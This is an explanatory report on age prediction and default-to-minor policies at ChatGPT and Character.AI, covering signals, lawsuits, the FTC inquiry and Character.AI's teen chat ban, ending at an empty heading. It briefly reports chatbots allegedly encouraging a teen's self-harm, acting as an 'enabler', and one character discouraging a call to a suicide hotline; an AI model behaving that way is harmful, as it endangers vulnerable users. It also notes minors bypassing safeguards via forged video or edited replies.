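# Age prediction in AI chatbots and the policy of treating uncertain users as minors

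## What is age prediction, and why did chatbot companies adopt it?

Age prediction uses behaviour, conversation and account data to estimate whether a person using an online service is under 18. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, both adopted it after families sued over harm to teenagers. Each company restricts accounts it judges to belong to minors. Adults wrongly classified as minors must prove their age to regain full access.

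OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late 2026, states that a prediction can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up, even on an account that already had the adult experience. For example, a 35-year-old woman might give her true date of birth when she opens an account, and months later her pattern of use might change, perhaps in the hours she keeps or the subjects she raises. She could then receive an email telling her that OpenAI's system now estimates she may be under 18 and that her account has moved to ChatGPT for Teens, the restricted version. To reverse this, she must send a live selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, an outside company that checks them for OpenAI.

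Some real complaints are similar. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, collected protests from Reddit and X in November 2025. One subscriber had replied to OpenAI that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI corrected the age by hand without asking for a document. After the wider launch in January 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described other paying adults with the same problem. These anecdotes are good evidence that the error happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

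### Four ways to establish a user's age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. Chatbot companies use four such methods, which differ in what the user has to do and in how they fail.

The oldest way to establish a user's age is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. It costs almost nothing and anyone can use it, but it fails whenever the user lies, because nobody checks the answer.

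A document check, or age verification in the strict sense, takes the user's date of birth from a reliable record. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, often along with a selfie so that the checking company can match the face to the document. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, rates these checks as accurate but not always available. Many people, especially minors, have no government identity document. Users must also trust a company they may never have dealt with to protect the image.

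Facial age estimation software estimates a user's age from a photograph or live selfie without identifying the person. Anyone with a camera can use it. Rescorla and colleagues explain that the software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old's face from an 18-year-old's, so an operator that wants to keep minors out has to refuse everyone who does not look clearly older. A 19-year-old with a young face is therefore likely to be refused. Minors can sometimes bypass the camera and submit forged video, more easily on a desktop computer than on a phone.

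Age prediction requires nothing from users beyond ordinary use. At launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed the signals as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The help page now adds the general topics of conversation. A new account has no history to analyse, so prediction cannot determine a user's age on first contact. Later, it is apt to misjudge people whose habits are unusual for their age. Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioural signals usable as a backup but less suitable as the main check. They also distinguish random errors, which come and go, from systematic errors, which recur under similar conditions. If the 35-year-old's working hours and questions about algebra homework make her look 16 this month, they will probably do so next month too, so waiting is unlikely to help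 her.

The terms for this technology are not yet settled. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* points out that the industry already had a name, "age inference", for what OpenAI calls age prediction. One purpose of the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 is to standardise such terms. Rescorla and colleagues, however, use "age inference" for methods that consult records tied to a person's identity, and they list behavioural signals separately. An accuracy figure for "age inference" could therefore refer to either kind of method, so it helps to check which one was measured.

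### Missed minors and wrongly flagged adults

A missed minor is a user under 18 whom the system treats as an adult, and a wrongly flagged adult is the reverse. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, simulated missed minors in a test published in October 2026. Its testers used accounts registered to adults and told ChatGPT they were 13. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed on the adult experience.

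An age-prediction system estimates the probability that a user is under 18, and the company chooses a cut-off above which it treats the account as a minor's. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, the company restricts only the accounts that look very young and treats many 16-year-olds as adults. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, it restricts more 16-year-olds but also more adults.

The result also depends on the base rate, the share of all users who are under 18. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are minors, and the system flags all of them along with one adult in ten. That makes 190 flagged people, 90 of them adults. If only 20 of the 1,000 are minors, the same system still flags one adult in ten, but 98 of the 118 people flagged are now adults.

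Some users' ages will always be uncertain, and a default-to-minor policy treats these users as under 18 until they prove they are adults. OpenAI announced such a policy on 16 September 2025. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) committed the company to applying the under-18 experience whenever it was "not confident" about someone's age or had incomplete information, and to giving adults ways to prove their age. This amounts to choosing a low cut-off, in the terms above. By January 2026 OpenAI had loosened its wording to "a safer experience", which is a weaker commitment.

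### The lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Online services have long relied on users to state their own birth dates, which works only if children answer honestly. This may have seemed tolerable when chatbots were seen as homework aids, but parents who went to court from 2024 described minors having long, intimate exchanges with software that lacked adequate safeguards for them. Asking for a birth date does not protect a 14-year-old who enters a false one, and a company that knows how easily children can do this will struggle to present the question as a safeguard.

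Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first prominent case in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14, after forming a deep attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026), Garcia alleged that Character.AI lacked safeguards to keep him out of an inappropriate relationship with the chatbot and did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. Two Texas families sued the company in December 2024, alleging that its chatbots had exposed a young girl to sexual content and encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself and turn against his parents.

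A federal judge refused Character.AI's request to dismiss Garcia's suit on First Amendment grounds (Associated Press, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen*, 2026). A chatbot company therefore could not count on free-speech law to end such a case early. In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders in 2024, agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court filings disclosed no terms, and the agreements still needed judges' approval. Settling does not establish whether a chatbot caused any of the harm. On 13 October 2026, Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI was bankrupt (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The January filings do not show whether the company still owed the families money by then, or how much of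 any payment Google was responsible for.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had taken his own life, alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had acted as an enabler. 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification* quotes a passage that compares the chatbot's replies with those of a trusted person, who might have shown concern and urged him to get professional help. In August 2026, Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* still reported the parents' claim as an allegation.

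Other plaintiffs followed. Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced seven suits in 2025 alleging psychological harm from ChatGPT. According to *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), a press release by the online-safety educator Safe on Social, eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, each sued the company in their own courts on 14 October 2026, alleging harm to children.

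On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they limit minors' use. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders don't require the companies to check ages, and a study of this kind ends in a report rather than a verdict. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, its findings on chatbots would appear in 2029.

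OpenAI announced its age-prediction plan five days after the FTC's orders and about three weeks after the Raines sued. Its two posts that day mention neither event and refer instead to conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. The link to the lawsuit is therefore an inference from timing, though a natural one. Character.AI responded more drastically in the autumn of 2025, when it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, acknowledging "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology.

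### Looser rules for adults

A company facing such claims could make one cautious product for everybody, but sorting users by age lets it restrict only minors and even give adults more than they had before. OpenAI has openly said it wants this. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), described the aim with a phrase the company uses internally, "Treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that adults should get flirtatious talk if they ask for it, and help with a short story that depicts a suicide if they want it, but that users under 18 should get neither, even for creative writing. When OpenAI launched its prediction system in January 2026, it again presented protecting teenagers and giving adults freedom as joint aims.

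OpenAI also had a planned product that depended on age prediction. Gulf News' *ChatGPT will now guess your age to protect teens from sensitive content* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was rolling out age prediction as it prepared an "adult mode" for early 2026, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will now try to predict your age to protect young users* lists "erotica for verified adults" among the planned contents. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget in August 2026 that, according to reporting at the time, OpenAI had held back the erotica features partly because its age estimation was not correctly identifying enough teenagers.

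His point shows a tension between the two motives. As the adult product becomes more permissive, a minor mistaken for an adult is exposed to more, and teenagers gain more by passing for adults. Rescorla and colleagues observe that, for age assurance in general, minors have less reason to get around it when the safer settings don't spoil the service for them, and more reason when it blocks something they want.

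Altman acknowledged that three of OpenAI's aims conflict: giving conversations with a chatbot the kind of protection the law gives to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, letting adults use the tools as they wish within broad bounds of safety, and giving teenagers significant protection. For teenagers, he ranked safety above privacy and freedom. OpenAI would therefore default to the under-18 experience when in doubt about a user's age. It would also try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Altman accepted that OpenAI would ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, which he called a privacy compromise for adults and "a worthy tradeoff".

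The essay offers little argument for the ranking beyond the technology's novelty and power, the needs of minors and the advice of unnamed experts. Altman ranked safety first "for teens", but OpenAI's companion post of the same day put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom without that limit. The broader wording fits the policy better, because a company that does not know which of its users are teenagers cannot limit the loss of privacy and freedom to them. The 35-year-old whose account was placed under a teenager's restrictions must either accept them or send Persona an image of her face or passport.

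## How does ChatGPT decide that a user may be under 18, and what changes then?

OpenAI was still building its age-prediction system when it announced the plan on 16 September 2025. It conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes have difficulty predicting a user's age. It told families that parental controls, due by the end of that month, would be the most reliable tool in the meantime. Some accounts apparently had the system by November, when adults began to complain about it on Reddit and X. A month later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) described the release as in its early stages. OpenAI released the system generally on 20 January 2026 on ChatGPT's consumer plans, which run from the free tier to the Pro subscription and exclude accounts that employers and universities manage.

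Age prediction came later to the European Union, probably reaching at least part of it between May and November 2026, but OpenAI appears to have published no launch date. In January, OpenAI promised an EU release "in the coming weeks", allowing for regional requirements. The system was still not available there in April, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), notes on a European Commission programme's website about a meeting between OpenAI employees and European child-safety organisations. In May, OpenAI again promised it "soon" in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a paper for European policymakers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) has no entry for an EU launch up to 30 October, although it records when some other features reached Europe. By November, however, OpenAI was telling users in Italy that verifying their age would exempt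 them from prediction, which would make little sense unless prediction was running there.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI named the restricted version of ChatGPT "ChatGPT for Teens" and added new features to it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are given this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI did not announce a new method of flagging accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the company expected to complete the worldwide rollout within two weeks and had not disclosed how accurate its predictions were in testing. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, wrote more cautiously that OpenAI would "attempt" to enrol all young users automatically.

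### The signals OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's January launch post and help page list slightly different signals for predicting age. The notes of the April meeting contain another, second-hand list.

| Signal | OpenAI, January 2026 | Better Internet for Kids, April 2026 | OpenAI help page, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the account has existed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Times of day when the user is active | Yes | Perhaps, under "activity" | Yes |
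| Patterns of use | Yes, "over time" | Perhaps, under "activity" | Yes, "how and when" |
| Age the user stated | Yes | No | Not among the signals, but still in use |
| General topics of conversation | No | Yes, as content requested | Yes |
| Language | No | Yes | No |
| Device settings | No | Yes | No |

The April list calls for some caution because it is another person's record of what OpenAI's staff presented. "Language" could mean a user's vocabulary and spelling, or the language in which the app runs. Still, the two extra signals are not implausible, because OpenAI introduces both of its own lists as examples and the model may well use signals that neither includes. The mix of signals also changes. In January OpenAI wrote that it was learning from running the system which signals improved accuracy, and that it would keep refining the model.

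A user who enters their age as 15 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, with no prediction needed. A user who enters 35 starts on the adult experience, but a prediction can later override the stated age. This difference makes sense because teenagers are much more likely than adults to have a reason to lie about which group they belong to.

OpenAI has not published most of what an outsider would need to check a prediction. It has not disclosed the type of model, the weight of each signal or the cut-off for treating a user as a minor. It also has not said how much history the model needs before it makes a first estimate, how often it makes a new one, or whether it processes the text of conversations or only labels such as "homework" or "mortgage".

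OpenAI also hasn't explained which accounts it used to train the model to recognise minors. Accounts whose owners admitted to being under 18 would be the easiest to collect, but a model trained only on those would learn the habits of honest minors, while the system is mainly meant to find those who don't admit their age. There is a fair argument for keeping the weights and the cut-off secret, since a 15-year-old who knew them could adjust his behaviour to pass as an adult. That is a much weaker argument for withholding the kind of model and the source of its training data.

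Signals like these could together outweigh an adult birth date, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one user in ten is a minor, so the odds that any given account belongs to a minor are 1 to 9. Suppose also that this account has an adult birth date, which minors are one-fifth as likely as adults to enter. The odds fall to 1 to 45, a probability of about 2 per cent. The user then asks about school algebra, which is four times as common among minors, and the odds rise to 4 to 45, or about 8 per cent. If she is also active mainly between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., and minors are three times as likely to keep those hours, the odds rise to 12 to 45, a probability of 12/57, or 21 per cent.

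A company would restrict this account if its cut-off were 20 per cent, but not if it were 50 per cent. The estimate is also too high, because it treats the two habits as independent, when people with homework tend to do it after school. OpenAI's model may work quite differently, but in any model that uses the birth date as one signal among several, enough contrary evidence can outweigh it.

### One account, step by step

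The 35-year-old in the earlier example gave her true date of birth and started on the adult experience. OpenAI's system can revise its estimate of her age as it gathers more evidence, so it could still classify her as possibly under 18 after months of trouble-free use.

When a new estimate moves a user's account into the teen experience, OpenAI notifies them in ChatGPT and by email, and both messages invite them to verify their age. OpenAI doesn't describe any warning before the move or any period for objecting before the restrictions begin. The account stays active, and the user can keep asking questions and creating things under the teen rules. The account settings also show whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18 or as an adult, but users can't correct their date of birth there.

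A user given teen protections can keep using ChatGPT without verifying their age. OpenAI also mentions a separate notice that makes verification compulsory and may set a deadline, but does not explain who receives one. If the user verifies their age through Persona, ChatGPT removes the restrictions, sometimes after a short delay, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account.

Her account might also return to the adult experience without any action from her. OpenAI says an account leaves ChatGPT for Teens if ChatGPT "determines" that its owner is 18 or older, but it does not explain what that requires. If an ordinary new estimate is enough, a change in her habits could restore her access, and another change could presumably remove it again, since only verification ends the predictions.

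A verified birth date also helps a real 17-year-old, because ChatGPT moves his account to the adult experience once the date shows that he has turned 18. A 17-year-old who has never verified his age may have a false date on his account, or a true one that OpenAI has no particular reason to trust. His conversations and the hours he uses ChatGPT will look much the same on his eighteenth birthday as they did the day before, so he may have to prove his age to leave the under-18 experience.

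Adults who do not want OpenAI to estimate their age can verify it in advance, though not every account offers this option. OpenAI also accepts objections by email but does not promise any particular result.

### What changes in the teen experience

The first restrictions were on content. The January launch post listed graphic violence and gore; viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour; sexual, romantic or violent role play; depictions of self-harm; and content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. OpenAI said it aimed to "reduce exposure" to such material, but did not promise to block it. The current help page omits depictions of self-harm from its list of examples. This is probably an edit to the page rather than a change in policy, because the August launch post still named self-harm among the areas with special protections.

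These restrictions are based on principles that OpenAI added in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. With users aged 13 to 17, ChatGPT should put safety first even where this conflicts with other goals, and should neither talk down to them nor treat them as adults. It should take extra care when a teenager wants help keeping unsafe behaviour secret, and urge the user to contact emergency services or a crisis line when danger is imminent. An adult novelist placed in the teen experience would notice the limit on violent role play almost at once, while someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might learn about the change only from the email.

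In August OpenAI added rules about how the chatbot presents itself. Beyond refusing romantic role play, ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language with under-18s, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web quoted Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that the model should also not call itself a friend. These rules address behavior that a ban on sexual, violent or self-harm content would not cover, such as a chatbot telling a lonely 14-year-old every evening that it had missed him.

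OpenAI presents the August version chiefly as a learning tool. Its Study Mode responds to a question with guiding questions and steps instead of a finished answer. A teenager or a parent with a linked account can set Study Hours, during which Study Mode is on by default. At other times, if a user seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, ChatGPT can show a homework reminder and steer them towards Study Mode. This could irritate the 35-year-old if she only wants the answer to an algebra problem to check her child's work. OpenAI reports promising gains in student performance from its early evaluation of such tools. Jonas mentioned randomised controlled trials but declined to give figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge the size of the benefit.

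ChatGPT already reminds users of all ages to take breaks during long sessions. Teenagers will see these reminders more often, and their versions emphasize that ChatGPT is an AI and that they don't have to reply to it right away.

Parental controls work only after a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, a process the parent starts by emailing an invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off memory, and stop OpenAI from training models on the teenager's conversations, which it does by default. According to the notes by Better Internet for Kids, a teenager cannot undo a setting that the parent has chosen, and linking the accounts automatically signs the parent up for safety alerts. OpenAI began with alerts about acute distress and added alerts about eating disorders and violent threats in the summer of 2026. Jonas explained that full-time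 employees review each flagged conversation before OpenAI contacts a parent, and that the company aims to make contact within an hour of the message. Parents cannot read the conversations.

Most of this does not help an adult placed in the teen experience, who has no parent linked to the account. OpenAI's plan to contact parents or the authorities about a teenager in danger did not cover a distressed adult mistaken for one. In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a feature called trusted contact, which lets a user name someone ChatGPT may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. The feature's description suggests that it is closed to anyone the system believes is under 18. If so, an adult wrongly flagged as a minor could have neither a linked parent nor a trusted contact.

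Advertising also depends on the prediction. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, excluding users who had said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be. It extended advertising to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and to the UK in June. Higher-priced plans carry no advertisements. Excluding predicted minors gives OpenAI a commercial reason not to set its cut-off too low, because in those countries it cannot show advertisements to adults on free accounts whom it wrongly flags.

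The help page mentions "some feature limits" without listing them, but according to the release notes, several newer products are only for users aged 18 and over. One is Health, which since July has let users in the United States connect their medical records. Another is the "dot", an agent that keeps working between conversations, which OpenAI launched in September for subscribers to some of its more expensive plans. OpenAI has not said explicitly whether a prediction alone removes these products from an account that already has them. If it does, an adult who pays at least $100 a month for Pro could lose part of what she pays for until she verifies her age.

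These rules describe how OpenAI intends ChatGPT to behave, which may differ from what a teenager experiences. OpenAI has begun to publish results from its own under-18 safety tests in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported on outside testing by Common Sense Media, which concluded that the promised guardrails were not working as OpenAI had described. If that is right, ChatGPT does not reliably follow the under-18 rules even when it correctly identifies a user as a teenager.

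### Does OpenAI still default to the teen experience?

OpenAI has changed the wording of its default-to-minor policy several times since September 2025.

| Date | Source | What a user of uncertain age receives |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI, original plan | "the under-18 experience" |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI, post on the under-18 principles | "an U18 experience" |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI, launch of age prediction | "a safer experience" |
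| April 2026 | Better Internet for Kids, meeting notes | "teen settings" and "a safer experience" |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, European blueprint | "a more protective experience" |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, launch of ChatGPT for Teens | Not mentioned |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, help page | Not mentioned |

Between December and January, OpenAI changed the result of the default but not the conditions for applying it. "A safer experience" might be another name for the under-18 version or a lighter set of restrictions. The two descriptions appear interchangeably in the April notes, which slightly favours the first reading, though the wording may have been the note-taker's.

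OpenAI's May 2026 blueprint suggests a more practical reason for the vaguer phrase. It applies the default to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, as well as to other users whose age OpenAI does not know well. A logged-out visitor has no account to move, no address for a notice and no linked parent. OpenAI can filter the replies that visitor receives but can't provide all of ChatGPT for Teens, so it needed a phrase broad enough to cover both cases.

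The blueprint is also the latest clear statement that the default is in force. In it, OpenAI described the default as its current practice and recommended that European regulation require the same of every AI provider. OpenAI has announced no change to the policy, and it would be odd to abandon it soon after asking lawmakers to impose it on the whole industry. The silence since August therefore looks more like an omission than a withdrawal, and the default probably still applies in some form.

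However, OpenAI does not seem to apply the default in its strict September 2025 form. A new account has no history to analyse, so it is the clearest case of the "incomplete information" that OpenAI said would trigger the default. If OpenAI restricted every such account, all adults would start in the teen experience and leave it only after building up a history or proving their age. But the help page describes accounts that start in the adult experience and move later, so a stated adult birth date seems to be enough at first.

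Common Sense Media's tests support the same conclusion, because its simulated 13-year-olds kept the adult experience after stating their age. When a user registered as an adult claims to be 13, their age is surely in doubt, so the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that resolves every doubt in favour of restriction. Accounts with a longer record might have produced a different result.

OpenAI may still treat uncertain users as minors. According to its current help page, ChatGPT restricts an eligible account if it predicts that the account "may belong to someone under 18". Read literally, "may" covers everyone whose age is uncertain, so OpenAI would not need a separate rule for them. But nobody outside the company knows the cut-off, so they can't tell how uncertain ChatGPT must be about an adult's age before it restricts the account.

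## How did Character.AI remove under-18s from open-ended chat?

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that minors would no longer be able to talk with its chatbots at all.

Character.AI users hold long conversations with characters that they or other users have invented or copied. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions video-game heroes and imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk. The characters stay in role, remember recent chats and can speak to users in voice calls, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on the Welsh government's education website. The company calls this "open-ended chat". Users can write whatever they like, and no plot or task ends the conversation. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that the average user spends 120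 minutes a day on the service.

### From a separate teen model to a ban

Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI used to claim its platform was safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Shortly after Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, Harrison Dupré's publication, Futurism, found many chatbots on the platform devoted to suicide. One character discouraged the reporters from calling a real suicide hotline.

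Character.AI at first kept teenagers in chat but gave them a different language model. In December 2024 it announced separate versions for adults and teenagers, according to *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*, a news article that the site Boorghani reposted. The teen version had tighter limits on romantic content and blocked suggestive replies more aggressively. Minors also lost the ability to edit a chatbot's replies, which users could exploit to add material that the company would otherwise block. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* adds that the company promised to show parents how long their children spent on the site and which characters they talked to most. Character.AI did not announce an age-prediction model until ten months later, so the teen version presumably reached mainly teenagers who had given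 their real age.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit, as Fortune (2025) reported. If teenagers used the service about as much as the average user does now, the first limit would have affected only about the heaviest-using half of them, and the later reductions nearly all.

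Character.AI explained the change by citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). If that worry is sound, a better filter could not have solved the problem, because a chatbot that never writes a sexual or violent sentence can still keep a 14-year-old talking until two in the morning.

SiliconANGLE reported that the ban would remove about two million of the service's 20 million users, or 10 per cent. A coalition of US states later gave a similar share in a court filing, according to Infobae. Of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million had been registered with a stated age under 18. The states' figure includes accounts that people may have abandoned and excludes minors who claimed to be adults. If the company's earlier figure also relied on stated ages, as the similar share suggests,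 the real number of minors was higher.

### What the age model looks at

Character.AI built an age prediction model, which it called an "age assurance model", to find minors who had lied about their age. The Verge (2025) reported that the model classifies users by the type of characters they choose to chat with, combined with other data from the site and from third parties. The company said it would run new and existing users through the model. PiunikaWeb, citing a Character.AI support page, lists login information and platform activity among the signals. Ars Technica's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (2025) also mentions users' conversations.

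A user's choice of characters could help reveal their age, and ChatGPT largely lacks this signal. Someone who spends every evening with characters from a school drama is perhaps more likely to be 15 than someone who prefers a retired detective. But the 35-year-old from the earlier examples may have loved a fantasy series set in a school since she was a teenager. If she talks mainly to its heroes, her choices will resemble those of its younger fans for as long as she likes the series.

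It is less clear what the third-party data includes. Ars Technica describes it as information from connected social media accounts. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, mentioned work with Google Play and Google sign-in while answering users' questions on Reddit on 31 October 2025. According to PiunikaWeb, the Google integration was meant to help the model wrongly flag fewer adults. An old Google account could well help with that, since someone who opened one 20 years ago is now an adult.

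Character.AI does not appear to have published a full list of its outside sources, so it is unclear which social networks contribute data and whether Google passes on a user's age, the age of the account or only confirmation of a login. The company also has not disclosed its cut-off or its error rates. Outsiders know roughly what kinds of evidence the model uses, but not how much weight a connected account carries compared with, say, a month of conversations with cartoon characters.

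### What a flagged user loses and keeps

Anand said Character.AI would immediately move predicted minors to the under-18 version. Since 25 November 2025, these users have been unable to create or talk to chatbots, though they can still read their old conversations. Adults can dispute a prediction through Persona, as they can on ChatGPT.

Minors keep several creative tools. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that they can still generate images, with safety limits. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* describes others that the company had launched earlier in 2025:

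- AvatarFX turns images into animated videos.
- Scenes places the user in a storyline that someone has already written.
- Streams shows two characters interacting with each other.
- Community Feed lets users share what they have made.

Teenagers can use only a narrower set of characters than adults, according to the company's community guidelines, which ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* archived.

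On the day it ended chat for minors, the company also launched Stories, its main replacement. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure game. A player picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one. The AI tells the story and stops often to let the player choose what happens next. Players can replay a story and take another branch. Stories keeps the characters but doesn't let teenagers talk freely with them, which is the part of the product that most resembles a private relationship.

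Being flagged has much heavier consequences on Character.AI than on ChatGPT. OpenAI moves a flagged account to ChatGPT for Teens, where the user can still ask about algebra, a recipe or a quarrel with a friend. A flagged Character.AI user loses open-ended chat, which is presumably what most people came for. Access to old chats and a branching game is a poor substitute for an adult who writes fiction with one character over many months.

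The difference also affects how each system can correct its mistakes. An adult wrongly flagged on ChatGPT can keep chatting, and those conversations might eventually lead OpenAI's model to a better estimate. On Character.AI, a wrongly flagged adult can no longer choose characters or write to them, so the model gets little new evidence of the kind it relies on most. Waiting is even less likely to help her than it would be on ChatGPT, and she will probably have to prove her age.

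A 15-year-old has a stronger reason to evade the age check on Character.AI than on a chatbot that lets minors chat with restrictions, because passing as an adult is the only way to get open-ended chat at all.

### How enforcement spread beyond the United States

The ban took effect in some countries before the age model did. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, tells parents that users under 18 lost open-ended chat on 25 November 2025, but PiunikaWeb reported that day that only accounts in the United States were facing age checks. Most likely, Character.AI immediately banned everyone who had stated an age under 18, but at first looked for false ages only among US users. An Australian 15-year-old who had claimed to be 25 would then have kept open-ended chat after the ban began.

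Anand had said beforehand on Reddit that the system would start in the United States and expand country by country to the whole world over the following months. Even the American launch was uneven, and PiunikaWeb found that some adults the system had flagged could not find the verification option in their settings.

Accounts of what happened in 2026 conflict. According to a guide that was online in August 2026 from Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises parents about online safety, users must take a selfie to reach AI conversations. Hwb's guide, also online that month, described a service without age verification, where children could easily enter a false age, and a company still "working to ban" under-18s from chat. That phrase fits November 2025 better than August 2026, so Hwb's guide was probably out of date. The Internet Matters guide is better evidence, and it suggests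 that checks had reached the UK.

It leaves unclear who has to take the selfie. If the requirement applies only to people who say they are under 18 or appear to be, it is an ordinary age appeal. If it applies to everyone, Character.AI has adopted a strict default-to-minor policy in Britain, closing chat to all users until they show they are adults. Internet Matters also notes that a new user can enter an age between 13 and 17 without any check. The missing check matters less because such an account has no access to chat.

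Some users reported a wider change in the spring. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Face Scan Age Verification* describes a face scan that went live in April 2026 and that many people failed on the first attempt. The writer, a user since 2024, needed two attempts. But RoboRhythms is a blog that recommends rival apps, and its articles are not fully consistent. *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out*, published in May, states that most adults pass the first stage without noticing. It also dates the system's launch to early 2026, although American users had encountered it the previous November. Character.AI does not appear to have confirmed any new requirement in April. The existing selfie check may simply have reached more users.

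### Objections to the ban

Meetali Jain directs the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit that has represented families suing Character.AI. In a press statement reported by Fortune, she called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would check ages or addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on its characters.

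This second objection is serious because it follows from the same facts as the case for the ban. If teenagers form attachments strong enough to justify ending the chats, some may suffer when the chats end. Character.AI does not seem to have answered Jain directly, but its plan partly addressed the objection by shrinking the daily limit over almost four weeks, so that teenagers had time to adjust, and by letting them keep their old conversations. In a message to its under-18 users, the company apologised and wrote that it did not take the step "lightly".

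That period of adjustment helped only the minors whom Character.AI could identify in the autumn of 2025. If the company followed the procedure Anand described, a 16-year-old whom the model first flagged in March 2026 would have lost open-ended chat at once, possibly after several more months with the same character. Nobody appears to have published a study of how teenagers fared after losing access, so the size of this harm is unknown.

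Jain also objected that the ban left in place design features that encourage emotional dependence, and that these features can harm adults too. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), she predicted that the next wave of lawsuits would concern adults. Character.AI's defence of the ban dealt only with teenagers. Anand told the New York Times, as quoted by Ars Technica, that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment" and that there were better ways to serve them.

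For adults, the company offered little in response beyond a reminder after an hour of chat, which it had introduced with the teen model. Average use was 120 minutes a day about a year after the ban, so long use did not end when the minors left. Long use is not in itself harmful, but Jain is right that an age limit does not help a lonely 19-year-old. To help someone like that, the company would have to change how its characters behave with all users.

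Character.AI has at least partly addressed some of her other complaints since October 2025. She told Bloomberg that the company had not explained what would replace chat for minors, and within a month it introduced Stories. The company has also disclosed some of the information its age model uses, but not how well the model works.

### How well does the ban hold?

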